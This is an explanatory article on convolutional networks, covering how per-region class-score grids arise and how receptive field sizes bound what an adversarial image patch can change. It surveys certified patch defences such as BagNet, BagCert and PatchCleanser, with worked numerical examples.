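# Grids of class scores in convolutional networks, and how receptive fields limit what one image patch can change

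## What are convolutions, class scores, patch attacks and certificates?

A convolutional neural network classifies an image by computing a score for each category it has learnt, such as "banana" or "toaster", and choosing the category with the highest score. Its basic operation, the convolution, works on one small neighbourhood of the image at a time. Many such networks can therefore give each region of the image its own class scores and combine these into a single prediction. An adversarial patch is a region of an image, in practice often a printed sticker, that an attacker has designed to make the network misclassify the image. If each regional score depends only on a small area of the image (its receptive field), a patch of known size can change only a limited number of scores, and it is sometimes possible to prove that no patch of that size will change the prediction.

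### Convolution on a row of numbers

A colour image is an array of numbers with a height, a width and three channels, for red, green and blue. An image 224 pixels on each side holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1.

A convolution takes a small set of weights, the kernel, and lays it over one stretch of the array. It multiplies each weight by the number underneath and adds up the products. Then the kernel moves along, and the same weights go to work on the next stretch. A single row is enough to show this. Take seven pixels, dark on the left and bright on the right, in whole numbers to keep the sums easy:

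1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 6, 6

Let the kernel be −1, 0, 1. In its first position it lies over 1, 1, 1 and gives −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. One step to the right it lies over 1, 1, 6 and gives −1 + 0 + 6 = 5. The complete output is 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, which is nonzero only where dark meets bright, so this kernel is a crude edge detector. In a real network, training sets the kernel's weights.

Three settings determine the shape of the output. Kernel size is the number of weights along one side of the kernel, here 3. Stride is the distance the kernel moves between positions. Padding is a border of extra numbers, normally zeros, added around the input to keep the output from shrinking.

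| Stride | Padding at each end | Output | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 2 | none | 0, 5, 0 | 3 |
| 1 | one zero | 1, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, −6 | 7 |

The 1 and the −6 in the last row are artefacts, caused by the "edges" between the picture and the zeros around it. If a row of *n* numbers is padded with *a* zeros at each end, a kernel of size *k* with stride *b* gives (*n* + 2*a* − *k*)/*b* + 1 outputs, with the fraction rounded down.

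If someone changes the fourth pixel from 6 to 100, the output with stride 1 and no padding becomes 0, 99, 5, −94, 0. The kernel covers the altered pixel in three of its positions, so at most three outputs can change. Only two do here, because the middle weight is zero. The first and last outputs stay at 0 whatever the pixel's new value.

On a real image, the kernel is a small square that spans all the channels and moves across and down. A 3×3 kernel over red, green and blue, for example, has 27 weights. The kernel's output is a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how strongly the kernel's pattern occurs at each position. A layer applies many kernels to produce a stack of feature maps. The network then passes each number through a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero, and the resulting stack becomes the input to the next layer.

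### From feature maps to a prediction

The final layer turns the features into logits, which are raw class scores that can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 become 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Argmax picks the class with the highest score, here the first. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so argmax picks the same class from the logits as from the probabilities. A convolutional network can also compute separate logits for each position, forming a score grid, before producing one set for the whole image.

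### The patch attack

Early work on fooling image classifiers mostly changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. A patch attack instead changes a few pixels by any amount and leaves the rest of the image alone. Others had already made stickers for stop signs, and spectacles that fooled face recognition, but the spectacles worked only for the face they were made for. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) introduced the attack in its general form, with a patch designed to work in any scene. The researchers optimised the patch's pixels to raise the average probability of a chosen class over many photographs, moving, turning and resizing the patch at random each time. Then they printed the result on an ordinary colour printer. VGG16, a standard classifier of the time, assigned "banana" a probability of 97% when given a photograph of a banana on a table,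 but assigned "toaster" 99% when the printed patch was beside the banana.

Later research on defences assumes a stronger attacker. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker may do, and the usual one for patches appears in Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020), in *PatchGuard*. The attacker picks one contiguous region, anywhere in the image and even on top of the object, and sets its pixels to any values at all. In symbols, if x is the original image, z is an image of the attacker's own making, and m is a mask with 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, the attacked image is

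x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ z,

where ⊙ multiplies the arrays element by element. The attacker may design a new patch for every image. The attack is also "white-box", which Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, define as full access to the network's architecture, parameters and gradients; a black-box attacker has none of this. Any wrong answer counts as a success. That makes the attack "untargeted", and easier than Brown's, which had to produce a toaster. In return the defender gets one piece of knowledge, an upper limit on the size of the patch.

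An undefended network does very badly under these rules. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, with patches covering 3% of each image. They tried only five random locations per image, and the network misclassified 99.9% of 5,000 images from the ImageNet collection.

Those patches were digital, and the attacker controlled every pixel exactly. *AdvScene* (2026) lists what a physical patch must survive, including printing, changes in viewpoint, distance and light, and noise in the camera's sensor. Real products can also be harder targets than research models. Most studies of attacks on traffic-sign recognition had tested only academic models until *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a paper at the 2025 NDSS security conference, reported the first large-scale measurement on commercial systems. Known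 attacks could succeed reliably against certain functions of these systems but generalised poorly to others. This is only weak evidence that the systems are safe, because the usual threat model assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the network, and an outsider testing a commercial product normally doesn't. A defence that holds against the digital attacker also holds against a printed sticker, provided that the sticker stays within the size limit and changes nothing outside its own outline.

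### What a certificate proves

The first defences against patches tried to find the suspicious region and erase or smooth it. They did well against existing attacks, but Chiang and colleagues (2020) showed that an attacker who knew about the defence could get around it. More testing would not have solved this problem, because a search that finds no successful patch doesn't show that none exists, and there are too many possible patches to try them all. A 32×32 patch fits into a 224×224 image in 193 × 193 = 37,249 places. In each place the attacker sets 3,072 numbers, and if each number has 256 possible values, the number of possible patches there has about 7,400 digits.

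A certificate is a proof that, for a given image x with true label y, the defended classifier returns y for every x′ the threat model allows. The proof bounds the effect that any patch content in any permitted location could have, rather than testing patches one by one, and checks that this effect is too small to change the prediction. New attack methods within the threat model therefore cannot invalidate the result.

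An image without a certificate may be open to attack, or the proof method may be too coarse to show that the image is safe.

Researchers conventionally report two figures for each defence, as in *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it both labels correctly and has a certificate for, so it can never exceed clean accuracy. No attacker within the threat model can push accuracy below the certified figure. Accuracy under a perfect attack lies between that figure and the accuracy under the best attack tried so far.

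*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is a defence that masks parts of the image and compares the predictions. For a square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. On a test set of 50,000 images, this means that no such patch can cause an error on about 31,050 of them. About 10,900 more are classified correctly when there is no attack but have no guarantee, and the remaining 8,050 are misclassified even without an attack.

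Every certificate depends on its threat model, sometimes heavily. The same researchers certified 68.2% of 500 ImageNet pictures against a square patch covering 1% of the image. When they let the attacker use any rectangle of that area, down to a strip one or two pixels wide, the figure fell to 49.8%. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. They certified 63.2% against one square covering 2% of the image, but only 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each.

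The check also needs the true label, so certified accuracy describes a labelled test set. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal make no guarantee about an individual picture that arrives when the system is in use, and that picture may already carry a patch. Zhou and colleagues built MRCert for this case. They attacked ImageNet pictures with 16-pixel patches. Among the pictures that then fooled the undefended classifier, MRCert gave 35.1% the correct label together with a certificate, while PatchCURE, an earlier masking defence, could certify none. But MRCert had a lower certified accuracy on ordinary test images, 57.8% against PatchCURE's 63.5%.

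Some defences guarantee only that a patch will trigger an alert. This is a weaker guarantee, so their figures are higher and cannot be compared directly with those for defences that must return the right label. "Certificate" here always means a guarantee of the correct prediction.

### Three datasets and a 2% patch

Most of the results come from three collections of labelled photographs. ImageNet is the hardest, with 1,000 classes. ImageNette is a subset of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart, such as golf balls, parachutes and churches. CIFAR-10 also has ten classes, but its pictures are tiny.

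| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images | Image size in pixels | Usual patch areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 | 224×224 after cropping | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| ImageNette | 10 | 9,469 | 3,925 | 224×224 after cropping | 1%, 2%, 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 32×32 | 0.4%, 2.4% |

ImageNet photographs vary in size, averaging 469×387 pixels according to *PatchCensor* (2021). In *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Metzen and Yatsura (2021) resize each one so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cut a 224×224 square from the centre. Patch sizes refer to this square, so a "2% patch" covers 32×32 pixels, or 1,024 of 50,176 (2.04%). Some networks take 299×299 images, for which the matching patch is 42×42.

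On CIFAR-10, the usual patches measure 2×2 and 5×5 pixels. Researchers often enlarge the images before classifying them, and the patch grows in proportion, so a 5×5 patch becomes 35×35 when the image is enlarged to 224×224. The usual sizes have hardly changed in years. *CertMask* (2025) uses the same percentages for all three datasets as PatchGuard did in 2020, and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems Beyond Consistent Samples* (2025) still treats 32 pixels as the common choice for ImageNet. This makes results from different years fairly easy to compare, but it also means that researchers know most about square patches of one fairly small size.

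A patch that covers 2% of a picture is about a seventh as wide and a seventh as high as the picture. A slightly larger patch was enough to defeat ResNet-50 on almost every photograph, though it left some 97% of the pixels untouched. The damage depends on both the patch's area and how many of the network's scores draw on the pixels under it.

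## How does a convolutional network produce a grid of class scores?

A standard classifier such as ResNet-50 outputs one set of logits for the whole image, but its last two steps are simple enough that one can recover a separate set for each region without retraining the network or changing its prediction. The convolutional layers turn a 224×224 image into a 7×7 grid of features, with 2,048 numbers at each position. Global average pooling then averages each of these numbers over the 49 positions. Finally, a linear layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 logits, each a weighted sum of the averages plus a constant bias.

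### Swapping the average and the linear layer

Let u_ij be the features in row i and column j of the grid, W the linear layer's weights and b its biases. Then

W · mean(u_ij) + b = mean(W · u_ij + b).

ResNet-50 averages the feature vectors from 49 positions, then multiplies the mean by the weight matrix W and adds the bias b. Applying W and b at each position before averaging gives the same result, because multiplying a sum by W is the same as multiplying each term by W and adding up the results, and the average of many copies of b is b. The network's output is therefore the average of 49 sets of logits, one for each position, and those 49 sets are the score grid.

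For example, a 2×2 grid might have two features at each position and two classes, cat and dog. The cat score is twice the first feature, minus the second, plus a bias of 1. The dog score is three times the second feature, minus the first, with no bias.

| Position | Features | Cat score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, 0 | 9 | −4 |
| Top right | 3, 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, 3 | −2 | 9 |
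| Bottom right | 1, 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Average | 2, 1 | 4 | 1 |

Averaging the two score columns gives the same bottom row as applying the two formulas to the average features. The prediction is "cat", by 4 to 1, although one cell scores strongly for "dog". Since the logits are the average of the cells' scores, a patch can change this prediction only by changing those scores.

Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, read the grids of five ready-made ImageNet classifiers this way. With ResNet-50, the correct class scored highest in at least one cell on the object in 94.3% of images. This test is lenient because one cell is enough. The correct class scored highest in only 33.7% of all cells on objects. The whole network classified 80.3% of images correctly, so the average is much more reliable than a typical cell. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend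 to misclassify, ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% correctly, but the correct class scored highest somewhere in the grid in 38.9%.

The identity holds only if every step after the features is linear. Suppose the network replaced negative scores with zero and then passed the two score columns to a further layer. Pooling first gives 4 and 1, which are positive and so don't change. Scoring each cell first gives 9, 6, 0 and 3 in one column and 0, 0, 9 and 0 in the other, with averages of 4.5 and 2.25. One can still compute scores for each cell in such a network, as Karjauv points out, but they no longer average to the network's output. Softmax is also nonlinear, so the identity applies to logits but not to probabilities. In the example, the image's logits give "cat" a probability of 95%, while the four cells' cat probabilities average 74%.

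The identity also fails for max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each feature instead of the average. Here it would take the 4 from the top left and the 3 from the bottom left, although no single position has both values, and the logits would be 6 and 5. Taking the maximum after the linear layer instead gives 9 and 9. The prediction then still depends only on the score grid, with the maximum replacing the average.

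### Where the grids came from

Researchers first built score grids to find objects in large images. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014) traces the idea to Matan and colleagues, who extended a digit classifier to read strings of digits, and to Wolf and Platt, who used a two-dimensional grid to find the corners of address blocks on mail.

In *OverFeat*, Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013) applied the method to ImageNet. They trained a network to produce one set of class scores for each 221×221 crop, then ran it over larger images to get a set for every window. The windows lay 36 pixels apart, so an image of 281×317 pixels gave a grid of only 2×3, and objects were often poorly aligned with the windows. The researchers repeated the last pooling step at nine offsets, which cut the spacing to 12 pixels and enlarged the grid to 6×9. They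 took the highest score for each class over the grid, then averaged the results over several image sizes and over mirror images. With one image size, the finer spacing lowered their faster model's top-5 error (the share of images whose correct class is not among the five highest scores) only slightly, from 17.12% to 16.97%. Using six sizes lowered it to 16.27%.

OverFeat still ended in dense layers, which have a separate weight for every number they receive and so seem to need an input of fixed size. In *Network In Network*, Lin, Chen and Yan (2013) used averaging instead. Their last convolutional layer produces one feature map for each class, and the average of each map goes straight to softmax. These maps make up the score grid, and Lin and colleagues called them "confidence maps". They made the change because dense layers tend to overfit, or fit the training images too closely, while an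 average has no weights to fit. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 10.41% with averaging, 11.59% with a dense layer, and 10.88% with a dense layer and dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting.

Network in Network also made heavy use of 1×1 convolutions. A 1×1 kernel combines only the features at a single position, so applying ResNet-50's linear layer separately at each position is a 1×1 convolution. ResNet-50 averages before scoring and Network in Network scores before averaging, but the two orders are equivalent because the scoring layer is linear.

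Older classifiers first needed their dense layers converted to convolutions. Long and colleagues explained that a dense layer that takes in, say, a 5×5 grid of features is the same as a convolution whose 5×5 kernel covers the entire input. A larger image produces a larger grid of features, so the kernel fits at several positions and gives an output at each. They converted AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest. The original took 1.2 milliseconds to score one 227×227 image. The converted version took 22 milliseconds to produce a 10×10 grid of scores from a 500×500 image, less than a fifth of the time that 100 separate runs would take. Their aim was segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Cells 32 pixels apart were too coarse for that, so they enlarged the grid inside the network and added finer detail from earlier layers.

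Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the grid to explain predictions. Their class activation map is the slice of the score grid that belongs to one class, without the bias. For "cat" in the example above, the map would be 8, 5, −3 and 2. They derived the identity with a sum instead of the average, and set the bias to zero because it hardly affected accuracy. To locate an object, they drew a box around the largest bright area of its map. On the ImageNet test set, their best network had a top-5 localisation error of 37.1%, though its training labels gave only the class of each image. AlexNet, trained with boxes drawn by people, had 34.2%. These results showed that the scores carry information about location, but a box around a bright area only roughly tests where the evidence lies.

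### One pass over the image, or many crops

A network without padding gives the same scores in one pass over a large image as it would if someone cut out each crop and ran the network on it separately. The row of pixels from the introduction to convolution, 1, 1, 1, 6, 6, 6, 6, is enough to show why. The kernel −1, 0, 1 turned it into 0, 5, 5, 0, 0. Add a second layer with the kernel 1, 1, 1, which sums three neighbours, and the output is 10, 10, 5. Each of these numbers depends on five pixels, and the row contains three crops of that length:

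| Crop | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 6, 6 | 0, 5, 5 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 6, 6, 6 | 5, 5, 0 | 10 |
| 1, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5, 0, 0 | 5 |

The results agree because a kernel has the same weights everywhere and uses only the numbers beneath it. But the crops overlap, so running them separately repeats work and takes nine first-layer sums instead of five. In *Fast Image Scanning with Deep Max-Pooling Convolutional Neural Networks*, Giusti, Cireşan and colleagues (2013) considered a network that reads a 95×95 crop at every pixel of a 512×512 image. They calculated that running the crops separately would take about 780 times as many operations in the convolutional layers as their single pass, which gives identical results.

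Strides and pooling limit which crops have scores in the grid. After a 2×2 pooling step, for instance, only crops that start at even coordinates have scores. Giusti and colleagues kept the other crops by repeating each pooling step at every offset, and OverFeat adopted this method for its last pooling step.

Padding breaks the equality. If each layer adds one zero at both ends, the full row gives 1, 6, 10, 10, 5, −6, −6 after two layers. The first five pixels on their own give 1, 6, 10, 4, −1. The first three numbers match the full row, but the last two do not, because zeros replace the sixth and seventh pixels. In two dimensions, the zeros affect outputs near all four edges. *Tiling and Stitching Segmentation Output for Remote Sensing* (2018) gives the example of a 5×5 image passed through two padded 3×3 layers, where the zeros affect every output except the centre. Buglakova, Archit and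 colleagues (2025) note in *Tiling artifacts and trade-offs of feature normalization* that, in general, padding affects outputs less than half a receptive field from the edge. OverFeat's middle layers pad their input, so its grid only approximates what separate crops would have given.

A network can also use the zeros at the border to detect position. In *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), a small network had to judge the order of two coloured blocks. During training, one class always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. The version with zero padding scored 99.8% when test images kept this arrangement and 8.4% when they reversed it, so it had learnt position instead of order. Two cells with identical pixels beneath them may therefore have different scores if one is near the border. This does not help an attacker reach more cells, because no patch can alter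 the zeros.

A more serious problem arises with layers that are not local, such as instance normalisation, which rescales each feature map by its own mean and spread and so makes every output depend on the entire input. Buglakova and colleagues cut microscope images into overlapping tiles and compared the network's predictions where the tiles overlapped. With instance normalisation, the predictions disagreed even far from the tile edges. They matched perfectly when the network used fixed statistics saved from training.

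### BagNet

By the identity, ResNet-50 already has a score grid, but each cell can depend on a very large area of the image. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) kept the general design but shrank that area by replacing most of ResNet-50's 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels and changing some of the strides. The resulting network, BagNet, comes in three versions, whose cells can each depend on a square 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side. Brendel and Bethge write this side length, the receptive field r, as q.

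*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), which uses the 33-pixel version, BagNet-33, describes the changes in more detail. ResNet starts with a 7×7 convolution followed by max pooling, while BagNet-33 starts with a 1×1 convolution followed by a 3×3 one. Each of BagNet-33's main stages then has a 3×3 kernel only in its first block, and the remaining blocks use 1×1 kernels. The network is still deep, but most of its layers only transform features already computed from a small square of the image, without adding information from outside it.

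For each square, BagNet computes 2,048 features, and a linear layer turns them into one logit per class. This gives a heatmap for each class, and the plain average of a heatmap is the image's logit for that class. BagNet is named after "bag-of-features" models, an older family of classifiers that counted small visual patterns and ignored their arrangement. BagNet also ignores the arrangement of its squares, but with 17-pixel squares it was still about as accurate as AlexNet on ImageNet. It processes around 155 images a second, compared with 570 for ResNet-50, the network it came from, because it shrinks the image less between layers and so has more positions to process.

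Small receptive fields and a plain average together give BagNet an exact property that ResNet-50 lacks. Let ℓ(x) be the logit of some class for image x, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be changes to two parts of the image that lie more than q pixels apart. Then

ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁ + δ₂) = [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₁)] + [ℓ(x) − ℓ(x + δ₂)].

No square of side q can touch both parts, so each cell responds to one change at most. The logit is an average over cells, so the effects of the two changes add up. If painting over a bicycle's front wheel lowers the "bicycle" logit by 0.3 and painting over its distant back wheel lowers it by 0.2, then painting over both lowers it by exactly 0.5. The same holds for any number of changes that are far enough apart. Brendel and Bethge remark that a picture of five loose wheels would therefore carry more evidence for "bike" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

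The BagNet paper also measured how closely ordinary networks come to treating the parts of an image independently. It divided images into a grid of squares and blanked out every second square in every second row, first one at a time and then all together, which covered about a quarter of the picture. If the parts did not interact, the separate effects would add up to the joint one. In VGG-16 they nearly did for parts more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions. BagNet's architecture guarantees additivity for every image, but in VGG-16 it is only an observed tendency, so an attacker can look for exceptions.

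### Why a bright cell can mislead

In most networks, a cell of a class activation map can use pixels far outside the square it covers when the map is laid over a photograph. The network's evidence may therefore not lie under the bright cells. Long and colleagues give receptive fields of 355 pixels for the cells of their converted AlexNet, 404 for VGG16 and 907 for GoogLeNet, all wider than a 224-pixel image.

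Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. The networks they studied classify birds by comparing each cell's features with stored examples of parts, such as a beak or a wing, and present the best-matching region as the explanation. The researchers altered only the pixels outside this region, using an attack designed to weaken the match. In one example the response fell by 75%, and in another the highlighted region moved.

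Karjauv tested whether background cells depend on the object by hiding it. Two of the five classifiers, Swin and MaxViT, use attention, which lets positions exchange information directly. In these two, the correct class came top in at least one background cell in about 90% of images. With the object hidden, the figure fell below 40%, so many of those cells had been using information from the object. For ResNet-50, it fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%. Hiding an object also makes an image look unnatural, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. In a photograph of a garden spider, some cells on the web switched from "spider web" to "garden spider" when a mask covered the spider. When Karjauv instead removed the spider with an image generator, these cells stayed at "spider web" until the mask was put back.

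The original class activation map requires average pooling and one linear layer, while Grad-CAM, a popular extension, also works with other networks. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, based on how strongly the output reacts to that map on average. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) showed that this can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use. The researchers built a version of VGG16 in which the first dense layer's weights for the bottom 9 of the 14 rows of features were fixed at zero. As a result, the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, could not affect the prediction. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, but Grad-CAM and most related methods marked areas within those 54 rows as important.

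The error that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found comes from giving each feature map a single weight. VGG16's dense layers can treat the same feature differently at the top and bottom of the image, which one weight cannot express. With average pooling and one linear layer, every position in a feature map has the same weight, so the error does not arise and the class map shows exactly how its cells add up to the logit. Those cells may still depend on distant pixels, however. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut off nearly two thirds of VGG16's feature grid, less than a quarter of the image became invisible to the network, because the receptive fields of the remaining cells extended far down into the rest of the image.

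BagNet's heatmaps are much easier to interpret because each cell's score depends only on a small, known square of the image. However, they don't show which pixels inside that square mattered.

### Grids in use today

Score grids are routine in biology and medicine. Microscope images are often too large for a computer's graphics memory, so segmentation programs process them in tiles and join the results. *SWITi* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the tiles overlap and the program discards the outer part of each prediction because padding has distorted it. Another common method averages the overlapping predictions, giving less weight to values near the tile edges, which hides the seams but does not remove their cause.

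Pathology slides are even larger. *Cracking Instance Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025) applies the identity to features computed from separate tiles of a slide to show how much each tile contributed to the diagnosis.

Soft-CAM is useful for screening because its heatmap and prediction come from the same calculation. *Soft-CAM* (Berens, 2025) replaced the final layers of ResNet-50 and VGG-16 with a 1×1 convolution followed by an average. On photographs of the retina, ResNet-50 detected diabetic eye disease with 89.9% accuracy both before and after the change. On chest X-rays, ResNet-50's accuracy went from 95.3% to 94.2%, and VGG-16's from 95.2% to 95.7%. The ResNet-50 results are expected, because by the identity the two versions can compute exactly the same functions, and training can produce small differences. VGG-16 has several dense layers, so replacing them does change which functions it can compute,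 but its accuracy did not fall. Neither network's receptive field became smaller, so the warning about bright cells still applies to these maps.

Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, tried to address that problem through training. Their model scores named properties, such as a lamp's shade or a cat's leg, with a 1×1 convolution and an average. The features come from a vision transformer, a network that relies on attention, so each position may hold information from anywhere in the image. During training, they blurred the region that showed the property and, separately, other regions of similar size. They rewarded the model when blurring the property's region lowered its score more than blurring the other regions did. On each of six datasets, the model beat the best earlier method by 8.6 to 42.2 percentage points on a measure of how well the evidence matched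 the marked regions. Such training weakens a cell's dependence on distant pixels in typical images, but it doesn't limit how much those pixels could change the cell's score.

Some medical models build on BagNet but are less local. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable Disease Detection* (2025) adds a transformer to a BagNet to capture relations between distant parts of the retina. The combined model produces a heatmap for each grade of diabetic eye disease in a single pass. Because attention passes information between positions, a cell's score can depend on pixels well outside its original small square.

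## How much of the image can affect one score?

In a network that contains only local operations, the kernel sizes and strides determine the receptive field. The weights don't affect it, so it is the same for every trained version of the network and for every image, including one that an attacker has designed. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, work back from a single cell to the image one layer at a time. They consider a single row of pixels, because the same calculation applies separately to height and width.

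### From one cell back to the image

The layers are numbered from 1 to L, and layer l has kernel size k_l and stride s_l. Let r_l be the width of the part of layer l's output that can affect the chosen cell. At the last layer, that part is the cell itself, so r_L = 1.

To go back one layer, consider the r_l kernel positions that produce this stretch. Each starts s_l further along than the one before, so the last starts s_l(r_l − 1) after the first. The last kernel then covers k_l values. The stretch in the layer below is therefore

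r_(l−1) = s_l(r_l − 1) + k_l = s_l · r_l + (k_l − s_l).

Subtracting 1 from both sides gives a simpler pattern, r_(l−1) − 1 = s_l(r_l − 1) + (k_l − 1). Going back through a layer multiplies the running total by that layer's stride and adds k_l − 1. At the image, where r = r_0, the result is

r = 1 + Σ (k_l − 1) · (s_1 · s_2 · … · s_(l−1)).

Neighbouring inputs to layer l are separated in the image by a number of pixels equal to the product of the earlier layers' strides. A kernel of size 3 spans two of these steps. A layer's stride therefore increases what every later kernel adds to the receptive field, but not what its own kernel adds. Pooling layers count as convolutions with the same window and stride. Steps that handle each position separately, such as replacing negative values with zero, have a kernel size of 1 and don't enlarge the receptive field.

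Le and Borji (2017), in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*, apply the formula in the other direction, from the image upwards, which gives the field after every layer in one pass. In their example, a network that locates people's joints, a 9×9 kernel in the first layer adds 8 pixels to the field's width, while an identical kernel after three pooling layers adds 64. The last three kernels contribute 240 of the final 400 pixels. Le and Borji call the whole field the "effective receptive field", a term other researchers use for the part with most of the influence.

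### A small field, layer by layer

Metzen and Yatsura introduced the certified defence BagCert in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*. It uses a network much like BagNet. The ImageNet version has one initial convolution, the stem, followed by eight residual blocks, which add their input to the output of their convolutions. Most of the blocks have only 1×1 kernels. Here is the receptive field calculation for the smallest model.

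| Layer | Kernel | Stride | Spacing of its inputs in pixels | Pixels added | Field so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Block 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Block 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Block 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Block 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 9 |
| Block 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
| Blocks 6 to 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 17 |

The total is r = 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 17. Adding a 3×3 kernel in block 7 widens the field by 8 pixels, to 25. Adding another in block 2, where neighbouring inputs are only 2 pixels apart, widens it by 4, to 29. Metzen and Yatsura used all three sizes. Their largest CIFAR-10 model has its six 3×3 kernels in the same places as the 29-pixel model, but its field is only 13 pixels wide because every stride is 1.

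The position of a stride within a block also affects the receptive field. The field is 17 pixels wide only if blocks 1 and 3 apply their stride in the 3×3 convolution. If a 1×1 convolution with stride 2 came first, the 3×3 kernels would act on a coarser grid and the field would be 23 pixels wide. A description such as "block 3 has stride 2" is therefore not enough to compute r.

### Where each field lies

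To locate a field in the image, let u_l and v_l be the first and last positions in layer l's output that can affect the cell, counting from 0, and let a_l be the padding on the left. The first kernel position starts at −a_l, so

u_(l−1) = s_l · u_l − a_l

v_(l−1) = s_l · v_l − a_l + k_l − 1.

Over the whole network, cell i covers the pixels from s·i − A to s·i − A + r − 1. Here s is the total stride, the product of all the layers' strides. A is the total padding, the sum over all layers of a_l times the product of the strides before layer l.

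BagCert's smallest model has a total stride of 4. With one zero of padding for each 3×3 kernel, A = 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 8, so cell i covers pixels 4i − 8 to 4i + 8. For example, cell 10 covers pixels 32 to 48, and cell 11 covers pixels 36 to 52. Cell 0 covers positions −8 to 8, of which eight are padding and nine are pixels.

Standard classifiers have far larger receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues published software to compute them and used it on well-known networks, all with a total stride of 32. The last column below comes from setting i = 0 in the formula for cell i.

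| Network | Receptive field r | Total padding A | Range of the first cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 195 | 64 | −64 to 130 |
| VGG-16 | 212 | 90 | −90 to 121 |
| MobileNet v1 | 315 | 126 | −126 to 188 |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 239 | −239 to 243 |
| ResNet-101 | 1,027 | 511 | −511 to 515 |
| Inception v3 | 1,311 | 618 | −618 to 692 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 3,039 | 1,482 | −1,482 to 1,556 |

The size of a receptive field depends on the layer at which it is measured. Long and colleagues gave 355 pixels for AlexNet and 404 for VGG-16, compared with 195 and 212 here, because they included the first dense layer after converting it to a convolution. In VGG-16, that layer becomes a 7×7 kernel whose inputs are 32 pixels apart, so it adds 6 × 32 = 192 pixels. In AlexNet, it becomes a 6×6 kernel and adds 5 × 32 = 160.

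ResNet-50's receptive field is 483 pixels wide, mostly because of its later stages. Starting from one pixel, the first 7×7 convolution adds 6 pixels and the pooling layer adds 4. The next four stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 convolutions of size 3×3, which add 24, 64, 192 and 192 pixels. Cell i covers pixels 32i − 239 to 32i + 243. A 224×224 image has pixels 0 to 223 in each direction and gives seven cells a side, numbered 0 to 6. The first cell covers −239 to 243 and the last covers −47 to 435. Every cell's range includes the entire image, so a patch of any size in any place can change all 49 cells. In VGG-16, the first cell cannot depend on anything beyond pixel 121.

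The position of the strides matters here too. The ResNet-50 that comes with the software library PyTorch applies them in the first 3×3 convolution of a stage, where the grid is still fine. The same sum then gives a receptive field of 427 pixels, with a total padding of 213. The first cell's field ends at pixel 213 and misses the last ten pixels, but the fields of all the other cells in the row cover the full width.

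Pixels near the centre of a receptive field usually influence the score much more than those at its edge, but a certificate has to account for all of them.

### Dilation and parallel branches

A dilated convolution spreads its weights out and skips the values between them. With a dilation factor of α, a kernel of size k spans α(k − 1) + 1 values, and this span replaces k in the formula. If the 3×3 kernel in BagCert's block 5 had a dilation of 2, it would span five values and add 16 pixels instead of 8. The receptive field would grow from 17 to 25 pixels, as it would with an extra 3×3 kernel in block 7, but without extra weights.

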